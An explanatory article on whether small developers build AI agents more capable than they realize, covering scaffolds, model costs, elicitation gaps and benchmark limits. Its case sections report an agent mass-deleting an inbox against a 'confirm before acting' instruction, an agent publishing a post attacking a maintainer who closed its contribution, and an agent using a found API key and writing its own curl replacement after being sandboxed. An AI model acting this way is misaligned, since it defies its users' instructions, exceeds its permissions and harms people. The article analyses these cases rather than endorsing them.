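# Amateur developers and AI systems more capable than their makers realize

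## How AI agents are built, and by whom

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a trained model, usually a large language model, to work through a task. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and individuals use them to run errands online. Only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Moonshot, train the models behind capable agents. Building the agent itself takes far fewer resources, and hobbyists, startups and small research groups do it in large numbers. These small developers lack the computing power and testing staff of a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models). Whether some of them build systems that can do more than they realize depends on where an agent's abilities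 come from: the underlying model, the software around it, the amount of computation it may use, or further training.

### From model to agent

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. It works on tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or parts of words. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six tokens. On its own, a model can only continue a text. It keeps no memory between requests, so the software that sends the requests must resend the whole conversation each time. The model and this software together form an agent when the software also searches the model's output for commands and carries them out.

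Willison follows a question about the weather in San Francisco through the process. The software first puts together a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt opens with the system prompt, instructions that users do not normally see, which tell the model that it can look up the weather by writing the name of a function and a city. The user's question comes next. The model writes out a call to the weather function with "San Francisco" filled in. This call is only text, so the software finds it and runs the real function. The software then adds the result (61°, partly cloudy) to the end of the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model now has the temperature and writes an answer. That answer contains no function call, so the loop stops.

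A function that the model can call is known as a tool. Coding agents usually have a dozen or more, and the most powerful tools run terminal commands or Python code. A developer can go from a weather function to a terminal with a few lines of code, but an agent with a terminal can do most of what a person typing at that computer could do, unless the developer restricts its access.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the cycle "plan, act, observe" and count a system as an agent only if it has this cycle. Repeating the cycle lets the system recover from mistakes, because an error message goes back into the prompt like any other result and the next attempt can take account of it.

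The software around the model is called a scaffold, harness or wrapper. Some engineers use these words for different layers, but in common use they are near-synonyms. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems, most of them for coding. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines, consisting of a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs terminal commands, a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, among the largest, has 43 tools, a permission system and a plug-in marketplace. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems to fix, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. This shows that a hobbyist can write a working agent in an afternoon, though the comparison mixes different models and dates, so it cannot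 show that the larger systems' extra code is useless.

### Renting a model or downloading one

A developer can use an underlying model in two ways. The maker of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters on servers that it or a partner controls and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download, run and modify them.

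People often call the second kind "open source", which overstates what they get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the formal definition of open source AI requires. A developer therefore has to test a downloaded model to find out what it has learned. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. In November 2026 the startup Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

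A model's size determines who can run it on their own hardware. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models at home, lists the largest at 2.4 trillion parameters and 4.9 terabytes at full precision. The 27-billion-parameter version takes up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but quantization, which rounds each parameter to roughly four bits, reduces that to between 16 and 19 gigabytes. A good gaming graphics card or a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold that. People who want to use the largest model can rent it by the token from a hosting company.

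Closed models became cheaper during the autumn of 2026. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 a fifth below the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI made the same cut with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, had raised its peak price for a million output tokens in August from 6 yuan to 27, or a little under $4 (吕, 2026, *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, in the business outlet Yicai).

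| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8 / $40 (Franzen) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4 / $20 (Franzen) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8 / $40 (Willison) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | $2 / $10 (Willison) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 9 / 27 yuan at peak hours, half that at others (吕) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open | none on one's own machine (Unsloth) |

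Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards, but only to cybersecurity and life-science users it has vetted. An ordinary Fable customer therefore builds on a model that can do some things its safeguards are meant to block.

### Inference budgets, fine-tuning and benchmarks

Inference means running a trained model, and an inference budget is the amount of computation, in tokens or dollars, that a system may use on a task. Agents use a lot of computation because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model processes *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second and so on, for a total of *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Fifty steps of 2,000 tokens make a conversation of only 100,000 tokens, but the model processes 2.55 million. At Fable's full input price, that costs $20.40. Providers charge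 much less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache, and at Fable's cache rates the same run costs about $1.50, not counting the model's output. Without that discount, most hobbyists could not afford long agent runs.

Developers can also set how much a model reasons, meaning how much intermediate text it writes before answering. Willison had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at several effort levels, and the drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max". More reasoning often improves the work, but not always. Franzen reports that on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at high effort and $44.70 at the maximum, but it scored lower at the maximum than at the setting just below.

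Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Unlike a change to the scaffold, it alters the model's parameters. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it, but customers of a closed model need the provider to offer the service. OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TrustList's business directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Fine-tuning can be difficult even with access to the weights. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, 18% named fine-tuning or customizing among their difficulties with open models.

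A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, tests whether a change to a program is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, but Fable ran at the second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. A score therefore reflects the scaffold and budget as well as the model. The same model might do better with a better scaffold or a larger budget, and researchers call this difference the elicitation gap.

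### Hobbyists, startups and small research groups

Hobbyists build agents for their own use or to learn how they work. In *Around the Loop*, Mann describes spending several months on a home-made counterpart to Claude Code. An earlier agent, built in a single lunchtime, gave a model only a terminal tool and proved "surprisingly capable". People like Mann can use the same models as a large company. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra into its coding agent Codex for individual subscribers on the day of release. Hobbyists can also run a model themselves, without a provider. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran that model on a laptop from a 17-gigabyte file, using the free program LM Studio. The amount of inference a home machine can do for a task depends mostly on how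 long the user will wait. One of Willison's drawings took 21 minutes with full reasoning and about two minutes, with a worse result, without it.

A startup builds agents to sell, or to do its own work with few staff. It can spend more than a hobbyist, and it has customers who will complain when the product fails. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software business, describes how the business bought a professional graphics card to run Qwen models. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still does not trust the model to run unsupervised, because it falls into endless loops and makes things up. Licences rarely restrict a firm this size. 吕 reports that Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require a separate contract only from hosting companies with more than $20 million of revenue in twelve months. Startups tolerate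 more risk than established companies do, and Reid and colleagues expect that startups may be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents. However, most of the agent startups Reid and colleagues know of still supply narrow agents.

Small research groups, inside or outside universities, build systems to learn from them. Early in November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published a paper on whether GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small neural network does from a plain list of its weights. They trained four small networks to play simplified computer games and showed the model the weights. They found that it could, although critics objected that the paper did not separate this from what the model does when it can also execute code. The next day, a hobbyist had one of the examples working with Qwen on a laptop, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Qwen 3.8 27B on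 my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Small research groups are better placed than the other two to run careful tests, but they usually test only for what they are studying.

Most small developers don't train models. Mozilla describes one exception, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. The typical small developer picks a model, writes instructions, connects tools and pays for tokens, so nearly all of the system's ability comes from the model. Reid and colleagues similarly find that agents now in commercial use owe much of their skill to deliberate work inside the companies that train the models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives more credit to the scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, and treats performance as a property of the model and scaffold together. The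 two views are compatible, because a good scaffold can determine whether an ability shows up in finished work, but only if the model already has that ability.

### From AutoGPT to personal agents

Small developers built some of the first AI agents. In the spring of 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, and the investor Yohei Nakajima released a short script named BabyAGI. Both programs ran OpenAI's models in a loop. They asked the model to split a goal into sub-tasks, had it work on the first, stored the result and asked for a new list. They drew enormous attention but finished little, because the models of the time repeated themselves and lost track of what they were doing. Even calling a tool was awkward for the software engineer Goedecke, who tried to build a coding agent on GPT-3 in 2023 and had to ask the model for text in a set format, then extract the commands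 from it. Three years later, personal agents such as Hermes and OpenClaw take on open-ended errands for people who may not program at all. Willison (2026) noted in February that OpenClaw had collected 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within three months of its first line of code.

Scaffolds improved in those years, but the models changed more. Their makers trained them to call tools in a standard format, and in 2025 reasoning became common among the leading models. Laboratories also began to train models on agent tasks, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each outcome (for example, whether the repaired code passes its tests), and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Models thus learned to plan and recover from errors, abilities that developers had tried to supply through early scaffolds.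 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this change by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4 reached a few minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached about twelve hours, according to Mozilla's summary of the data. A developer can move an agent from the older model to the newer one by changing a name in a settings file, without altering the rest of the program.

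## What counts as a system more capable than its developer realizes

When a developer changes the model's name in a settings file, the system gains new abilities that the developer didn't write and may not know about. People then say that the system is more capable than its developer realizes. They use the phrase for at least four different claims, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

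| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen behaviour | The system did something its developer had not expected. |
| Unmeasured ability | The system can do something its developer never tested. |
| Beyond the maker's tests | The system performs better than the company that trained the underlying model had measured. |
| Unnoticed danger | The system has passed a danger threshold (a level of capability at which a laboratory or government calls for extra safeguards), and its developer does not know. |

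### How the claims come apart

Unforeseen behaviour is an event, but the other claims concern levels of ability, and notation helps keep them separate. Suppose that performance on one kind of task, such as finding security flaws in software, can be measured on a single scale. Let *C* be the system's real capability, meaning the best it would do with a stated amount of help from prompts, tools and computation. Let *D* be the level its developer believes it has, *M* the level that the model's maker measured, and *T* the danger threshold. The system has an undetected capability if *C* > *D*, goes beyond the maker's tests if *C* > *M*, and is an unnoticed danger if *D* < *T* ≤ *C*.

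For most hobbyists who are surprised by their system, *D* < *C* ≤ *M* probably holds. The system can do something they did not know about, but the maker has it on record and may have described it in the documentation published with the model. They would learn about it from an hour of reading. If *C* > *M*, the capability is undocumented, and somebody has to run new tests to find it.

The same distinction matters for danger. If the maker's measurement has reached the threshold (*M* ≥ *T*), the maker knows about the problem and can attach safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2. A hobbyist building on Fable may not know what the safeguards block, but Anthropic does. It is worse when *M* < *T* ≤ *C* and *D* is also below the threshold, because then neither the maker nor the developer has a reason to add protection.

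Unmeasured ability is by far the easiest of the four to establish, and on its own it means little. A developer who builds a restaurant-booking agent won't test whether it can translate French, but wouldn't be surprised to learn that it can. Small developers leave nearly all of their systems' abilities unmeasured. An unmeasured ability becomes an undetected one only when the developer also believes the system lacks it, or has no belief either way.

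The claim that a system goes "beyond the maker's tests" is interesting only when the system does harder tasks, or does tasks more reliably, than the maker's results would have led a reader to predict. Makers can test only a sample of the tasks that users will think of, so if any untested task counted, almost every agent would qualify.

### Capability, propensity and permission

An agent deletes someone's email only if three separate conditions hold: it can operate a mail program, it starts deleting, and it has access to the account. Capability is what a system can do when someone prompts it well, gives it suitable tools and gets it to try. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Permission is what it has access to, including files, accounts, networks, and keys, which are secret strings that let a program use a service on somebody's account.

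Capability, propensity and permission each need a different check. Testing capability means setting the task deliberately and helping the system succeed. Testing propensity means watching many ordinary runs, because a tendency may appear in only one run in a hundred. Permission takes the least work to check, since a developer doesn't have to run the model to list what an agent's user account can open. After a surprise, it helps to ask whether a weaker model, different instructions or training, or narrower access would have prevented it.

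By this test, several well-known incidents with OpenClaw, the personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, have little to do with hidden capability. Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", and it began mass-deleting her inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her account of failing to stop it from her phone and running to the computer. People already knew that agents could delete email. The problem was one of propensity and permission, because the agent disregarded an instruction and had the access to do damage. If anything, its failure to follow the instruction showed a weakness. Yue also works on AI safety professionally, so being surprised by an agent doesn't mean that someone is an amateur.

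Another agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, offered a code contribution to the charting library matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Any current language model can write an angry blog post, but it was startling that this agent wrote and published one.

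Even an odd tendency may come from a person's instructions. Moltbook, a social network for agents, became famous for screenshots of agents scheming against humans. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview with OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, the host argues that people had prompted many of those posts to share the screenshots. Steinberger agrees that nobody can tell how much the agents wrote on their own. He also had his own agent act at intervals on the prompt "surprise me", according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger's First Public Appearance Since Clawdbot's Viral Launch* (2026), a summary of another interview. That prompt will produce behaviour the developer did not foresee, but such behaviour is weak evidence of an ability the developer did not know about.

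Giving an agent access to a computer can also produce surprises when people forget what is on it. In OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview*, a transcript of his conversation with the startup investor Y Combinator, Steinberger describes a friend who asked an OpenClaw agent to look through his computer and write a narrative of his past year. The result was so good that the friend asked how the agent had done it. It had found audio files that he had recorded every Sunday, more than a year earlier, and since forgotten. Steinberger once shut down an agent that he had placed in a public chat channel, went to bed, and woke to find that it had answered 800 messages, according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), which summarizes an interview he gave to OpenAI. He had forgotten a setting on his Mac that restarted the program within five seconds whenever it stopped. Someone who didn't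 know about the setting might conclude that the agent had restarted itself.

In a later talk summarized in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger argued that users need to understand what authority their agents have. He singled out agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Such an agent can leak its owner's secrets if a stranger's text misleads it, even if its abilities are ordinary. Developers cannot simply remove the access, because agents have to read files, use credentials and run commands to be useful, as the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly observed in a quote in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

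### The voice message

The best-known story of an agent exceeding its developer's expectations is about the earliest version of OpenClaw. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, was an experienced programmer. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* that he had spent thirteen years building a company whose PDF software ran on more than a billion devices. He wanted an assistant he could reach by phone, so in November 2025 he spent about an hour connecting WhatsApp to Anthropic's Claude Code. His program passed each incoming message to Claude Code and sent the reply to his phone. He added support for images in a few more hours. The year is inferred from Willison (2026), who described the project as two months old in early 2026.

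Steinberger then went to Marrakesh with friends for a birthday. The internet connection was poor, but WhatsApp worked, and he used the agent constantly to translate signs and find restaurants. While walking through the city, he sent it a voice message asking about a restaurant, without stopping to think that he had built no support for audio. A typing indicator appeared, and about ten seconds later the agent answered.

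He asked how it had done that. In his retelling on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the agent explained that the file had no ending, such as ".mp3", to identify its type, so it had read the header, the first few bytes, and recognized Opus, a compressed audio format. It had then converted the recording with ffmpeg, a free program for processing sound and video. It would have used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, to turn the speech into text, but Whisper was not on the computer. Instead, it had found an OpenAI key on the machine and used curl, a standard command for sending data over the internet, to send the recording to OpenAI's transcription service. The service had returned the text, and the agent had replied as it would to a typed message.

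This account comes from the agent itself, and Steinberger has repeated it from memory in several interviews. The versions agree on the order of events but differ on small details, such as whether Whisper was missing or failed to install. In his interpretation, the agent avoided installing Whisper because it knew that the download would take minutes and that he was impatient, but the steps would look the same if the agent had simply tried the next thing that might work. The steps themselves are easy to believe, because each is a routine terminal command and the reply could not have made sense unless something had transcribed the message.

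The agent's use of the key alarmed people. On the podcast Steinberger says only that the agent "found" it, which makes it sound as if the agent took the key without permission. He gave a fuller answer in the OpenAI interview of February 2026, in response to critics who called the incident a security risk. "I put the key in the environment exactly for that reason," he said, according to a summary by Stellar Moments. The environment here is a set of values that programs can read when they start, and developers commonly keep keys there for their software to use. Steinberger added that the agent worked in the same environment and of course should have access. If the summary quotes him correctly, he had deliberately given the agent access and failed to foresee only this use of the key. His explanation is weaker evidence than the story itself, because he gave it after the criticism and the quote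 comes from a third party's summary.

Steinberger clearly did not foresee the agent's behaviour, and he had never tested it on audio. The agent also had a capability he had not detected, for a few weeks at most, because he believed that voice messages would not work and they did. The relevant maker's tests are Anthropic's, and the episode almost certainly did not go beyond them. Identifying a file, converting it and calling a web service is ordinary work for a coding agent with a terminal. Anthropic may never have tried this exact task, but its results on harder programming tasks would have led anyone to expect success.

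Steinberger drew a broader lesson from the voice message, telling Y Combinator that coding is creative problem solving and that models trained to be good at it carry the skill over to the real world. That may be true, but the message is a poor test of it because the agent needed only programming to understand the request, even though the request was about a restaurant.

Press accounts sometimes hide the difference between a model's maker and the developer who builds a system on it. Roytburg writes that Steinberger needed one hour to build "the model", but Steinberger wrote a small scaffold in that hour. If he had trained a model, the developer surprised by the system would also have been the model's maker. Scientific American correctly states that OpenClaw "isn't a new AI model".

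The magazine's own reporter set up OpenClaw with Claude early in 2026 and forwarded it some voice memos to transcribe. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it and saved the transcripts to a document, so the ability did not depend on Steinberger's key. OpenClaw had grown a great deal by then, and its instructions may have helped, but the natural explanation is that a capable model with a terminal can find more than one way to get the same result.

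Taking tools away from an agent achieves less if the agent can build replacements. Steinberger later moved his agent into a Docker container, an isolated environment with very few programs and no curl. Stellar Moments reports that the agent wrote a crude replacement from scratch, using a C compiler and the basic functions for network connections. Removing curl only made the task less convenient, because the container still had a compiler and a network connection. Blocking the network would have stopped the agent whether or not it could write a new curl. A developer who underestimates an agent's capability can therefore misjudge which permissions matter.

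### A drug-design company

A case from 2022 fits the idea of an undetected capability much better, although it involved neither an agent nor a language model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, used AI to search for new medicines. The organizers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited it to talk about how such technology could be misused. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) quotes what the company's scientists and their co-authors wrote afterwards: "The thought had never previously struck us." To prepare the talk, the company redirected its software to look for harmful compounds instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the software had proposed a large number of compounds that it rated as highly toxic, some of them known chemical weapons and some new.

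Nobody made any of these compounds. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not that the compounds were as toxic as the software predicted. The company's discovery concerned only one step towards a weapon. A chemist would still have to synthesize the compounds, which takes skill, materials and equipment.

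Within that limit, the company had a system with *C* > *D*. The company knew its software well but had no idea that it had possessed this ability all along. The software had never done anything unforeseen, and years of normal use would not have revealed the ability, because the software's propensity in normal use was to avoid toxicity. A question from outside the company revealed it.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals already predicted toxicity in order to avoid it, so its scientists could have worked out the risk with an afternoon's thought. They were unaware of it because they had never asked. They wrote that people in their field are not trained to consider misuse and that machine learning research does not require it. A short list of questions might have been enough to alert them, whereas a developer who suspects that a system has a dangerous skill but cannot afford to measure it needs a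 different remedy.

The company built and ran the software itself, so there was no separate maker whose tests it could exceed. The case comes close to unnoticed danger without clearly reaching it. Governments and laboratories want safeguards on subjects like chemical weapons, but in 2022 nobody had set a threshold for a drug-design program, and a list of predicted compounds is hard to place on a scale of danger.

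### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In February 2026, newspapers reported that Sammy Azdoufal had wanted to steer his robot vacuum, made by the Chinese company DJI, with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. This let him extract a security token, a piece of data meant to prove that he owned his vacuum. The servers responded as if he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. He told the technology site The Verge about the access and did not exploit it.

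The extra power in this case came from DJI's servers, so it is only superficially an example of an amateur building something far more powerful than intended. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* attributes the access to a security bug that made the servers accept one vacuum's credentials for thousands of others. DJI's public statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, acknowledges a "backend validation issue." If DJI had fixed its servers beforehand, Azdoufal and his assistant would have controlled only one vacuum. With the bug in place, a programmer who wrote the app by hand would have had the same access he did.

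The episode belongs under unforeseen behaviour, and the surprise was about permission. Azdoufal could not have discovered the problem by listing his own accounts and keys, because on paper he had access to a single device. The access a credential gives can differ from the access it is supposed to give, and the cause may be on a computer that the developer has never seen.

Lichtenberg treats the story as a warning about AI because coding assistants let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. That is a fair point about the assistant's capability, but Azdoufal knew about this capability and was using it on purpose. He was also not an untrained member of the public, since TechSpot identifies him as head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties. A survey by the security firm Thales, which Lichtenberg also cites, is more relevant to developers who connect agents to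 real accounts. Only 34% of the organizations surveyed knew where all their sensitive data was. The rest could not have said what an agent with broad access to their systems could reach.

### The argument in numbered steps

These cases do not establish how common undetected capabilities are, but the general argument that they exist does not depend on anecdotes.

1. Models can do more than standard tests show.
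2. Cheap changes to a model's tools, instructions, inference budget or training bring out some of this extra ability, beyond what the model's maker tested.
3. Small developers do not test for it.
4. Nobody else catches it soon.
5. Therefore, some systems now in use have undetected capabilities.

Premise 1 makes *C* > *M* possible if the "standard tests" include the maker's own. But the premise is about models in general and does not establish *C* > *M* for any particular hobbyist's agent, since a clumsy scaffold can make an agent perform worse than the maker's figures. The premise also lends some support to undetected capability, because a developer who relies on published scores may underrate the system.

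Premise 2 includes the claim that real systems go beyond the maker's tests, and its last clause matters most. Makers also use scaffolds and large inference budgets. If a hobbyist's improvements only match a set-up the maker has already tried, the hobbyist may be amazed, but the maker will not be. The voice message supports only this weaker version. To support the full premise, someone would have to show a small developer's system beating the maker's best recorded result on the same task.

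Premise 3 supports the claim that a system can have abilities its developer has not measured. The cases here illustrate this but do not show how common it is. Steinberger put his agent into a public channel before building any way to isolate it, and he releases code he has not read. He also met a design agency owner who had never had custom software before and now ran about 25 small web services made with the agent. Steinberger recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the owner told him, "I don't even know how they work, but they work." Many people like them also could not afford thorough testing.

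Developers who don't test for an ability can still discover it through ordinary use. Steinberger ran no evaluation of audio but learned about the ability within seconds, because the agent used it in front of him. Ordinary use informally tests whatever users ask for. People usually cite unforeseen behaviour as proof of undetected capability, but it is also one of the main ways that developers discover such capability. An ability can stay hidden much longer if nobody requests it and the system has no tendency to display it, as at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Premise 3 is strongest for abilities of that kind and rather weak for the convenient, everyday ones in the anecdotes.

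Premise 4 determines how long the ignorance lasts and who shares it. Without it, the conclusion could still be true of each system for its first few days. Outsiders do sometimes catch problems quickly. DJI says that it found the flaw in its servers during a routine review in late January and that two independent researchers then reported the same one. Once OpenClaw became popular, security researchers sent Steinberger a large number of reports, and one of the weaknesses they flagged received the maximum severity score of 10. But these researchers were looking for faulty access controls, not testing what a model can do. They also chose a famous project and a large manufacturer, and an agent with one user gets no such attention.

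The conclusion requires only that one hobby project have one harmless ability its owner has not noticed, and premises 1 and 3 nearly guarantee that much. The claim that amateurs are building systems whose abilities would surprise Anthropic or OpenAI is much stronger, and it requires premise 2 in its full form. None of the premises concerns danger. To show that an unnoticed ability is dangerous, the argument needs a further premise that in some field, such as hacking or biology, the ability is large enough to put a system above a danger threshold. If the system is built on a large laboratory's model, the laboratory's tests must also have placed that model below the threshold, or the laboratory would already know. A specialized model that a small company trains for itself may have no outside maker and no agreed threshold, so the developer's own curiosity may be the only safeguard.

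## The gap between a model's test scores and what it can do

The argument's first premise is that models can do more than standard tests show. A test records what a model did with one prompt, one set of tools and one limit on computation. A model that solved 40 out of 100 problems can solve at least those 40 under those conditions. It may have failed the other 60 because they were too hard, because the instructions were unclear, or because it reached the token limit before finishing. The score alone doesn't show which, so evaluators treat it as a lower bound on capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this point to makers' own tests, since an outsider with more resources or different hunches about the model may get better results from it.

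### Defining the gap

Let a method *m* be everything an evaluator can choose about a test apart from the model and the tasks: the prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts, token limit and any fine-tuning. Let *S*(*m*) be the score that the model would average with that method over many runs. Let *B* be a budget of money, computation and skilled labour. The best performance available within the budget is then

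*C*(*B*) = the maximum of *S*(*m*) over all methods *m* that cost no more than *B*.

This is the real capability *C* from the previous section, with a price on the help. If the evaluator used method *m*₀, the elicitation gap is

*G*(*B*) = *C*(*B*) − *S*(*m*₀).

If *m*₀ costs no more than *B*, the gap cannot be negative, because *m*₀ is one of the methods being compared. A larger budget can widen the gap but cannot narrow it. A published score is therefore a lower bound only for people who can afford *m*₀. A hobbyist with $50 may be unable to reproduce a score that a laboratory spent $5,000 to obtain, which would make the gap negative for the hobbyist.

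Nobody can calculate *C*(*B*) exactly, because nobody can try every method. Evaluators try some methods and report the best result, which should make the measured gap smaller than the true one. But chance can make it larger. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The scores will typically vary by about five points either way, and the best will be near 59%, so the evaluator will seem to have found a nine-point gap where none exists.

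The usual remedy is to tune on some questions and report results on others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, suggests using two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. The network counts tuning on the final questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they dropped.

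A score can also overstate a model's broader ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train for, and that test questions leak into training data. A model that scores high on such a benchmark did produce the right answers, but it may do worse on similar tasks elsewhere. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability at the tested tasks under the tested conditions. Applying that bound to "programming" or "hacking" in general requires a further argument that the tasks represent the field well.

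### One model, five scaffolds

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. All five ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but differed in their prompts, workflows and tools, so the comparison tests how much the choice of method can matter when the model stays the same.

| | Issues | Share of 300 |
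|---|---|---|
| Every scaffold solved it | 52 | 17% |
| The weakest scaffold solved it | 102 | 34% |
| The best scaffold solved it | 147 | 49% |
| At least one scaffold solved it | 184 | 61% |

Someone who tested GPT-4o with the weakest of these scaffolds would have gotten a score 15 percentage points lower than with another free one. Hao and colleagues emphasize that the model could solve 37 issues that the best scaffold missed, and they attribute those misses to the scaffold rather than to the model.

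That reading overstates what the model can do, for two reasons. First, the count seems to come from one run of each scaffold, and a model that fails an issue once may solve it on a second try with the same scaffold. If GPT-4o had a 50% chance of solving each of 40 of the 300 issues under any scaffold, a single run would solve about 20 of them and five runs together would solve about 39, so luck alone would account for about 19 extra issues. Second, no single system scored 184. To match that score, a developer would have to run all five agents on every issue and know which answer to keep. The benchmark's tests can identify the right answer afterwards, but a developer with a real bug often has no such tests.

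The 15-point difference between the weakest and best scaffolds is stronger evidence. But it also comes from a model built before makers trained heavily for agent work, so the 2026 scaffold experiments are a better guide to newer models.

### Whose budget?

A token limit can hide an ability completely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete one range, "The Last Ones", and no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of the models could do it.

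Thirty million input tokens cost $240 at Claude Fable 5.2's full price. A hobbyist might pay that once out of curiosity but probably wouldn't for each of a hundred tasks. Other tasks need fewer tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that success on software engineering tests rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computation improved performance on two cyber ranges by about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. If that pattern holds, a model's best performance can only be defined for a particular budget.

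More computation doesn't reveal more of a model's ability when the tasks are too easy. With only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from earlier in 2026, succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which would take a person 12 hours. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much further their ability extends.

Evaluators who worry about misuse decide how much effort to put into elicitation by asking who might misuse the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computation they can obtain. At least one laboratory has a similar policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that elicitation effort should match the resources of the people it is worried about. The reviewers gave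 the policy 75% on this point and wanted it to state what resources it assumes and how much computation goes into fine-tuning.

For amateur developers, whether the first premise is true depends on the choice of budget. Most individual hobbyists have less money and skill than the laboratory that tested their model, so for them the gap may be zero or negative. But together, hobbyists and small research groups try far more methods than any laboratory can, on tasks that no laboratory thought of. The premise is therefore much more likely to hold for at least one user of a model than for any given user.

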